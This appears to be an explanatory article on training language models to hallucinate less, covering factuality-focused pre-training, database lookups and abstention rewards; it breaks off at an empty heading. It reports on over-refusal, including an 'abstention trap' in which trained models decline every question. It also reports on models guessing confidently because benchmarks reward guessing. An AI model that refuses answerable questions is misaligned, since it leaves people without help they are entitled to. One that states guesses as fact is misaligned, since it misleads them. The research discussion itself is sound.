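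Pruning duplicates or surplus facts removes text that may be true. Removing false text should reduce the misconceptions a model copies from people, but it can't supply facts the corpus lacks, such as a person's birthday. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how much ordinary filtering helps. They continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SlimPajama, a web corpus whose makers had filtered it aggressively for quality and safety. The model's average score on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 44.0. Its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common human misconceptions, fell slightly, even though cleaner text should reduce these errors most.

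This is weak evidence against filtering. SlimPajama's makers did not select text for truth. Tan and colleagues used this model as a baseline for another method and did not compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. They also object more generally that if developers remove all false and low-quality text, the model never learns how to respond well when a prompt contains such text. That is a reason to change what the model learns from bad text, which requires a different objective.

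### Adding an "I don't know" token

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tried to make a model more factual by changing its training objective. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* concentrated the loss on the later part of each sentence, where they expected more factual errors. The model still learned to imitate its training text, so this objective gave it no new way to express doubt.

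Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, provided one by adding a token to the model's vocabulary that means "I don't know". Ordinary training text never contains this token, so normal pre-training would teach a model never to use it. Cohen and colleagues changed the training target whenever the model's top prediction was wrong. They moved a share λ of the target from the correct word to the new token, where

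λ = ½ × (1 − p_correct / p_top)

Here p_correct is the probability the model gave to the correct next word, and p_top is the highest probability it gave to any word. Suppose the text says "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives 20% to "France" and 50% to "Germany". Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3, and the target becomes 70% "France" and 30% "I don't know". If "France" is already the top prediction, λ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the model from putting any probability on "I don't know". The factor of ½ ensures that "I don't know" never gets a larger share of the target than the correct word.

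The method needs no labelled data, but it treats doubt about wording the same as doubt about facts, because whenever the model predicts the next word wrongly, some of the target probability moves to the new token. Cohen and colleagues report that the method did not harm the model's ability to write longer texts.

Their largest test used Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on a further billion tokens. They compared it with an alternative that requires no training, called semantic entropy, which samples several answers from the original model and accepts one only if most of them agree in meaning. Their published precision and recall figures convert into shares of all questions as follows:

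| Test | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 52.5% | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" token | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA | Original model | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
| PopQA | Semantic entropy | 20.4% | 9.3% | 70.3% |
| PopQA | "I don't know" token | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

The new token cut wrong answers on TriviaQA by more than half without losing any right ones. On PopQA, which asks about individual people, places and works, it cut wrong answers by more than 90%, but the model also lost over two-fifths of its right answers. Training on the same text with the ordinary objective made almost no difference, so the extra text did not cause these changes.

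These results fit the theory well, because the altered objective no longer keeps δ small. The method reduces guessing but adds no knowledge. Most of the information about which answers are unreliable seems to have been in the model before this training, since using semantic entropy with the original weights achieved most of the same reduction. The trained model's practical advantage is that it needs to generate only one answer instead of several.

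Cohen and colleagues started from finished base models, partly because pre-training a competitive one from scratch would have been too expensive, and partly because λ depends on the model's probabilities, which had to be informative already. Their method is therefore closer to mid-training than to a new way of pre-training. It failed on the smallest models they tried, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, which lost most of their right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) pursues the same goal entirely in post-training, using reinforcement learning that gives some reward for "I don't know".

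### Judging the model's own text during pre-training

The self-improving pre-training method of Tan and colleagues supplies the negative examples that ordinary pre-training lacks. It relies on an existing model that has already been through post-training, and works as follows:

1. The training software splits a document into a prefix and a suffix, which is the next 128 tokens.
2. The model in training writes several continuations of the prefix. The strong model may also write an improved version of the original suffix.
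3. The strong model judges the candidates, which can include the original suffix, the rewrite and the new continuations.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring candidate more probable and the lowest-scoring one less probable.

Early in pre-training, the model writes nonsense, so the judge mostly chooses the original text or the rewrites. As the model improves, the judge chooses the model's continuations more often. The rejected continuations are the negative examples.

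The factuality experiments used a simplified version of the full design. Tan and colleagues took the finished 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it for another 2,000 steps, with 16 continuations per prefix and no rewrites. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared each continuation with the original suffix and gave 1 point for no hallucination, half a point for a possible one and none for a definite one. The reward also included a separate score for general quality. Tan and colleagues pre-trained some models from scratch, but they did so to improve safety.

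The average factuality score rose from 42.3 for the original model to 57.6, which is the 36.2% relative improvement that Tan and colleagues report. Compared with the 44.0 of the model that received ordinary further training, the improvement is about 31%. Neither figure means that the model hallucinated a third less often, because the average combines several kinds of score:

| Test | Graded by | Original model | Ordinary further training | Self-improving pre-training |
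|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing web text | GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore (checked against Wikipedia) | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, summaries | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| HaluEval, questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| TruthfulQA, one true option | Answer key | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
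| TruthfulQA, several true options | Answer key | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |

The three largest gains are all on tests graded by the model that also supplied the rewards, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's biases as a judge. It was also instructed to ignore vague, off-topic or unusual content that is still plausible, so a continuation with few checkable claims could get full marks. The TruthfulQA results are better evidence of a real improvement because they don't depend on the judge. On that test, the method beat ordinary further training by 6 to 7 points.

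The model probably gained little knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, it scored 27.9%, compared with 26.4% for the original model and 25% for random guessing. It seems more likely that the training taught it to avoid the sort of statement the judge marks as false. Such a small model has little knowledge to draw on, so these results don't show how the method would affect a large one.

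Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower than ordinary pre-training, but expect it to become worthwhile as computing power grows and good text runs short. Comparing 16 continuations in pairs for quality takes 120 judgements per prefix, on top of the factuality judgements, and results got worse when they compared every continuation with just one other. The factuality run covered about half a million prefixes. Kimi K2's pre-training corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens would yield about 120 billion suffixes of the same length. A developer working at that scale would probably have to reserve the method for a short stage after ordinary pre-training, as Tan and colleagues did for factuality.

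## Can a model be pre-trained to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Developers can also combine the two approaches by pre-training a model to fetch facts from a database while it writes. The argument for this starts with how much factual knowledge a model's weights can hold.

### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) pre-trained models of many sizes on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of knowledge each stored. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birth date in their data has 67,200 possible values, so it takes about 16 bits. Across different model shapes and data sets, well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

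At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or about 870 million of these birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less information than that. *How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but that figure includes everything a model retains about its training data, not just the facts it can recall when asked.

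Storage space therefore doesn't look like the main problem. Llama 3.1 8B should have room for 16 billion bits, yet it answered only about 7% of SimpleQA's questions. The catch is that models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. They stored much less when they saw facts less often, or when "junk" text without useful knowledge surrounded those facts. Applied to a model with 7 billion parameters, the measurements imply:

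| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Equivalent in birth dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits | 870 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits | 440 million |
| 100 times, with seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 350 million bits | 22 million |
| The same, with a marker at the start of useful text | 0.5 | 3.5 billion bits | 220 million |

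The marker can be as simple as the name of the website the text came from. It recovers much of the loss, but a fact that appears only once or twice is still unlikely to be stored in the weights, whereas a database can store it after a single entry.

### What the theory says about lookups

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that a model's size limits how many facts it can recall from its weights. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". Suppose there are N people, and attribute a has |V_a| possible values. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings, and each possible set of facts needs its own setting. It follows that

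P ≥ (N ÷ b) × Σ log₂|V_a|

where the sum runs over all the attributes. In their experiments, each person had four attributes, with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, which comes to about 31 bits per person. With b set to the practical figure of 2, a million people need at least 15.6 million parameters, and two million people need twice as many.

A second theorem shows that lookups remove this limit. A network of at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people if it can query a database. It has to recognise which attribute the question asks about, copy the name into a query and copy the result into its answer. The number of parameters it needs grows with the square of the number of attributes, but not with the number of people.

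Both theorems describe idealised conditions. The first requires perfect recall and allows every combination of values. Real facts often follow patterns, and when Houliston and colleagues made members of a family share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to learn the facts. The second theorem assumes a complete, correct database and questions in a fixed format. It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The facts also take up as much space as before, but they are stored in the database, which the theorem doesn't count as part of the model.

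Experiments on very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, broadly matched the theory. Models that had to memorise needed roughly eight more parameters for each extra fact, which works out at about one bit per parameter. Models with a database also needed to grow at first, but the size they needed levelled off at around 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts than that were still memorising their training examples, and when Houliston and colleagues gave them a new database, they did worse than a model that always returned the same value. Models learned the general rule for writing a query only when they were trained on a large enough variety of facts.

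Houliston and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Given enough facts, the models learned to query a database in fewer than 20 training steps. Memorising the same facts took far longer and lowered scores, most of all for the smaller models, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage.

If post-training can teach lookups this quickly, pre-training a model to do them is worth the expense only if it has some other benefit. One possible benefit is that it could keep the facts out of the weights in the first place.

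### Limited memory language models

Early systems that combined pre-training with retrieval did not try to make models look facts up instead of memorising them. Google's REALM (2020) learned to fill in missing words using retrieved documents. DeepMind's RETRO (2022) added a mechanism for reading passages from a store of trillions of tokens, and Meta's Atlas (2022) trained a retriever and a language model together. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, credit REALM and RETRO with showing that retrieval during training can reduce memorisation. But RETRO, for example, still stores knowledge in its weights.

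Zhao and colleagues' own method discourages the model from memorising facts that the database holds. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of documents. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769.
2. A second model filters out badly formed or unpredictable entries, and the remaining examples train an "annotator" with 8 billion parameters.
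3. The annotator works through the whole pre-training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts it extracts form a database of 54.6 million entries.
4. It also inserts a lookup into the text before each fact. "Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769" becomes "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → 15 August 1769] 15 August 1769".
5. A new model trains on this text from a random start, but the loss leaves out the value inside each lookup.
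6. When the finished model writes a query, software finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value. The model then continues writing.

The second step needs a filter because GPT-4o could see the whole passage when it marked the facts. Some of its queries therefore relied on information that came later in the text, as Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, an earlier version of the paper. A model that writes from left to right could not have produced those queries.

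The fifth step changes the training objective to

L = −Σ m_t × log p(x_t | earlier text)

where x_t is the token at position t. The multiplier m_t is 0 for tokens in a looked-up value and 1 for nearly all others. The model thus gets no penalty for failing to predict Napoleon's birth date inside the lookup. The date after the lookup still counts, but by then the model can copy it. An arbitrary fact has become a copying task, and Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason why models must get those wrong.

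Zhao and colleagues trained four of these models, with 124 million to 382 million parameters, and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same text without lookups. FActScore measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can fill in the missing end of a sentence, and PopQA tests it with questions about lesser-known subjects.

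| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382M parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited memory model, 382M | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Same model without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Limited memory model, 355M | 23.9% | 58.7% | 52.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 355M, with RAG | 20.1% | 75.8% | 37.5% |

With lookups, the 382-million-parameter model did almost as well as a model 18 times its size on two tests and far better on the third, but about two-thirds of the claims in its biographies were still unsupported. Zhao and colleagues raised the probability of lookups when the model wrote biographies and forced a lookup at the blank in T-REx, so these scores don't show how reliably it would start a lookup without this help. The comparison with RAG is also weak, because the small GPT-2 model was not trained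 to use retrieved documents.

### Editing, deleting and what is lost

Correcting a fact in an ordinary model means changing its weights, which may disturb other knowledge. In a model that looks facts up, someone can edit or delete the database entry instead. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After they removed the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned those facts, and its other answers did not get worse. A leading method that changes the weights somewhat reduced the model's general performance.

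However, Zhao and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.2 1B, a finished assistant that they fine-tuned to make lookups, not on a model pre-trained from scratch. The result is evidence for the database and the altered loss, but not for changing pre-training. Deletion may also be less complete in the pre-trained models. Without its database, the 382-million-parameter model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences. Some of those endings may be easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but they accept that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

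Without its database, the model did worse than the ordinary model on both tests. Lookups also add tokens during training and use, and an 8-billion-parameter annotator must first process the entire corpus. Kimi K2's corpus, for example, is about 5,000 times as large as the Wikipedia text in this experiment. Scores on five tests of general language understanding barely changed, but the models averaged only about 38%, where random guessing would get 31%, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the method harms other abilities.

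### KARLA: lookups added after pre-training

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, use a similar loss but start with a finished base model and an existing database. They sampled facts from YAGO, their general database of 109 million facts, and had GPT-5 mini turn the sample into about 37,000 short paragraphs containing lookups. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on this text. They made each of YAGO's 99 usable relations, such as "population", a single token, so the model cannot generate a relation that the database lacks.

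Variety in the examples mattered, as Houliston and colleagues also found. With 100 examples or fewer per relation, the models hardly ever wrote a correct query. Accuracy rose sharply with 500 examples, and all four model sizes did about equally well with 1,000.

Crespin and colleagues compared KARLA with the original models and with a form of RAG that puts the database's facts about the subject in the prompt:

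| Method | PopQA, 0.6B | PopQA, 8B | FActScore, 0.6B | FActScore, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.4% | 27.3% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Facts in the prompt | 54.5% | 58.7% | 53.1% | 58.2% |
| KARLA | 78.6% | 80.6% | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| KARLA without descriptions in the prompt | 56.0% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 38.7% |
| KARLA when every lookup fails | 17.7% | 27.2% | 23.2% | 35.9% |

KARLA's smallest model beat the original 8-billion-parameter model by a wide margin on both tests. It also did much better than RAG on PopQA. Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA outperformed RAG on biographies too, but in their figures it did so at only one of the four model sizes. Much of KARLA's performance depends on a short description of the subject that the software adds to the prompt. Without it, the smallest model wrote biographies hardly more accurate than the original model's. PopQA also favours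 KARLA, because its questions and much of YAGO come from Wikidata, and Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles.

A test of KARLA on edited facts bears most directly on whether a model needs pre-training to look facts up. The test replaced the facts of 400 entities with those of other entities of the same type, so that Paris might receive London's population and area. With 4 billion parameters, KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time without further training, compared with 87.3% for RAG. The difference was largest for the best-known quarter of entities (95.6% against 77.8%), probably because the model had memorised their original facts most strongly. KARLA's base model had learned the original facts in ordinary pre-training, yet a modest amount of post-training was enough to make it use the database's facts instead.

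This weakens the case for keeping facts out of the weights from the start. Doing so still helps if a developer must ensure that a model cannot reveal a deleted fact, or wants a very small model. Post-training seems to be enough for correcting facts.

### Where lookups fail

A model can look up the wrong fact. On YAGO, KARLA's models identified the right subject in more than 99% of queries but chose the expected relation in only 87–91%. Some mismatches may be harmless, since more than one relation can fit a sentence. In other cases the model receives a true value that doesn't answer the question.

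Zhao and colleagues' sample biographies contain such a case. The 176-million-parameter model began a sentence about the footballer Ko Itakura with "On", which called for a date. It then looked up which club he had joined, received "Kawasaki Frontale", and wrote "July 30, 2015", a date the lookup had not supplied. The ordinary model of the same size made a far worse error, describing Itakura as an ancient Japanese settlement. Forcing the 382-million-parameter model to choose only queries that exist in the database did not solve the problem and lowered its FActScore from 31.9% to 23.5%.

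Entries can also be missing or wrong. A database extracted from the training data can make up for a model's poor memory of that data, but it can't supply facts the data doesn't contain, and these missing facts are the source of Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate. An entry can be wrong because the source text was wrong or because the annotator misread it.

A failed lookup signals that the fact is missing, but neither system uses this signal well. In the biography tests, Zhao and colleagues' software returned the word "unknown", which the model had not been trained to handle. Crespin and colleagues made 10% of lookups fail during training, but they taught the model to fall back on its memory, so its PopQA accuracy was close to the original model's when every lookup failed. An alternative would be to train the model to decline to answer when a lookup fails.

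A database of this kind can hold single values, such as Napoleon's birth date, but much knowledge, such as his reasons for invading Russia, does not fit. Even lists cause trouble, since KARLA picks one award at random when a person has won several. KARLA also needs further training before it can use a new relation, and its designers leave questions that need chained lookups for future work. Zhao and colleagues considered storing knowledge as questions and answers instead, but worried that the annotator would hallucinate facts while writing them. They think RAG is better suited to long or unstructured material, and a model can learn to search for such material in post-training.

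## Can a model be trained to admit what it does not know?

A model answering from its weights gets no signal that a fact is missing, as it would from a failed database lookup, so it must judge whether it knows the answer. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that a base model already has much of the information it needs to make this judgment. Whether it then declines to answer depends largely on what its later training rewards.

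### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is (Observation 1). If a model's best guess has a 1% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing hallucinations. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is therefore training it to guess. Right-or-wrong grading also rewards guessing by models that can search, whenever the search fails to settle the question.

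The remedy is to take away points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t)

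| Confidence target (t) | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. Some exams for people already penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

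Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence target in the instructions for each question. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, no model is best overall unless it is always right, because a high penalty favours models that abstain more often and a low penalty favours models that guess more. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adapt to every target. They call this ability behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at different targets. They also want these penalties added to established benchmarks, because developers who do well on a separate hallucination test could still lose ground on the tests that dominate the rankings.

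### Teaching new facts in post-training

Developers could instead fill the gaps by fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks. Gekhman and colleagues warned against this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share of answers it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers slowly and hallucinated more as it learned them. Kalai and colleagues describe the pattern as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise. A likely reason for the rise is that these examples teach the model to answer confidently even when its weights hold nothing to support the answer.

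Later experiments by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers alone and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Without retrieved documents, its error rate rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. The original model had declined to answer 14.8% of the questions, but the fine-tuned one declined none. About two-thirds of the increase in errors therefore corresponds to the drop in abstentions, and the rest to the drop in correct answers. Fine-tuning did less harm when the prompt included documents, raising accuracy by 3.4 points and errors by 4.8.

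A model can still learn facts after its original pre-training. Active Reading added a great many to a finished base model, but it needed billions of words of varied study material rather than a set of questions and answers.

Fine-tuning can also teach abstention directly. In a method called R-Tuning, developers find the questions a model cannot answer and replace the correct answers with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues did this for questions the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. R-Tuning reduced Llama's error rate without documents to 33.5%, but it also reduced accuracy to 19.9%. It also made the model decline questions on subjects outside the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 83.0% right, while the R-Tuned model declined to answer 91.3%.

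### Leaving claims out of long answers

Factuality tuning trains a model to keep the claims it is sure of in a long answer and omit the rest. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues described the approach in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* in 2023. They had a model write several versions of the same answer and scored each by how many of its claims were accurate. They then used preference training to make the model favour the more accurate versions.

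In their biography results, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote about 19 true and 6.4 false claims per biography before this training, and about 17 true and 2 false ones afterwards. The share of false claims fell by 58%. The model seems to have improved by leaving claims out, and it was fairly good at choosing which ones, since it dropped more than twice as many false claims as true ones.

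*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents FENCE, a separate model that gives more detailed feedback by checking each claim against documents and writing a critique. The critiques guide revisions of the draft answers, and the main model then learns to prefer the revised answers that score best. Xie and colleagues report that training with FENCE improved Llama 3 8B's score on FActScore by 14.45%. The revisions avoid adding little-known facts, for the reason Gekhman and colleagues identified, so most of this gain probably came from correcting or dropping doubtful claims rather than from new knowledge.

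FActScore is the percentage of a biography's claims that are true, so a higher score may mean only that the biography is shorter. A single safe sentence could score 100%. Readers also need to know the number of true claims.

### Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention without anyone deciding in advance which questions a model should decline. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

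They trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times. Each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers:

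| Response | Advantage if all responses except right answers get −1 | Advantage if abstentions get 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.90 |

Training with only two reward values discourages abstention as much as error. Adding a third value encourages abstention in this group because most of the attempts failed. If most had succeeded, the advantage of abstaining would have been negative.

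Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The results for Llama, averaged over the four sets, were:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents: original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Without documents: two reward values | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
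| Without documents: TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| With documents: original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| With documents: two reward values | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| With documents: TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

Without documents, TruthRL cut the model's errors by more than 60% and lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. With documents, accuracy rose as errors fell. However, training that rewarded only right answers raised accuracy further, so TruthRL's caution sacrificed some accuracy. Of the answers TruthRL gave, 30% to 40% were still wrong. On the hardest CRAG questions, where almost no method found a right answer, it declined to answer 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong. It did not become overcautious on GSM8K, where its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

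Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, the model declined 15.4% of questions under the negative reward, 24.0% under the neutral one and 33.7% under the positive one. They conclude that the neutral reward is best because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score. But that score is the right answers minus the wrong ones, which is exactly what the neutral reward trains for. The best reward depends on how much harm an error does. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, for example, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher than the neutral one, at 51.6 to 49.2.

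### How sensitive are models to the reward?

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward more widely. Two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, were trained on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1.

With an abstention reward of r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 is greater than r, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The confidence threshold is therefore (1 + r)/2. The table compares this threshold with what the models did, including the untrained models when they had the fifth option.

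| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

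At a reward of −0.5, neither model ever declined. This was expected, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so already meets the threshold. At higher rewards, Granite changed abruptly, from declining 7% of questions to declining 78%, and then all of them. Qwen changed more gradually but did not always benefit. At a reward of 0, it made about as many errors as before training, and its share of right answers fell by almost 10 percentage points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

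Before Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, it hardly ever abstained, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Training raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never declined to answer. They then tried fine-tuning Granite before reinforcement learning, using data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. It made fewer errors than the first version but also gave far fewer right answers, because training on the random labels had also led it to decline problems it could solve.

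### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines questions it could have answered correctly. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced this partly to how GRPO compares responses. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstention always has the positive advantage in them. These groups outnumber those containing both a right answer and an abstention, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. In some of their runs with TruthRL's rewards, the model soon declined every question. All responses then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

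KARL sets the rewards for each group of responses according to whether any of them is right. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use these rewards. The other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups in that half without a right answer don't push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's rewards.

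Gao and colleagues trained the same two models as Wei and colleagues on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. These are the results on its test questions and on BioASQ, a biomedical set that they did not use in training:

| Model and test | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | Original model | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
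| Llama, Natural Questions | TruthRL's rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama, BioASQ | Original model | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama, BioASQ | TruthRL's rewards | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama, BioASQ | KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | Original model | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | TruthRL's rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
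| Qwen, Natural Questions | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL substantially reduced errors in all three cases and slightly raised accuracy. In the first case, the error rate fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. Gao and colleagues call this a 38.6% reduction in hallucination, but it is a drop of 38.6 percentage points, or about 70% in relative terms.

It is less clear that KARL is better than TruthRL. KARL gave more right answers, but it also made more errors. If a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, KARL scores higher on both Llama tests, while TruthRL's rewards do slightly better for Qwen, with a net score of 6.8 against 2.1. One reason for the extra errors may be that KARL treats a question as answerable after a single success. If a model is right only 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts will still include at least one right answer 57% of the time, and KARL will then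 penalise abstention as heavily as error. This encourages guessing at odds that would be unacceptable in medicine.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps TruthRL's rewards but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. In the earlier example, with two right answers and four wrong ones, p̂ is 1/3, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to 0.63. With four right and two wrong, it falls from −0.30 to −0.63. TIAR adjusts the advantage rather than the reward because changing the reward would also weaken the signal from rare right answers.

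Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing information and no known answer. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer. For Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL's rewards on only 17 of the 31 data sets. Pan and colleagues report that TIAR had the best F1 score in five of six categories, but this count includes categories where it tied or led with only one of the two models. It came first outright in one category for Llama and two for Qwen. Each result also comes from a single training run, so TIAR's advantage over TruthRL remains uncertain.

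AbstentionBench raises a further difficulty, because a model that can decline a defective question may not be able to recognise when it doesn't know an answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem asking for x² + y without defining y. For such questions, they reward a model for saying "I don't know" and for identifying what is missing. To prevent over-refusal, they deduct a point if it declines an answerable question, but nothing if it answers wrongly. This teaches the model to spot faulty questions, but it also rewards guessing when a question has an answer the model doesn't know.

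### Collapse into constant abstention

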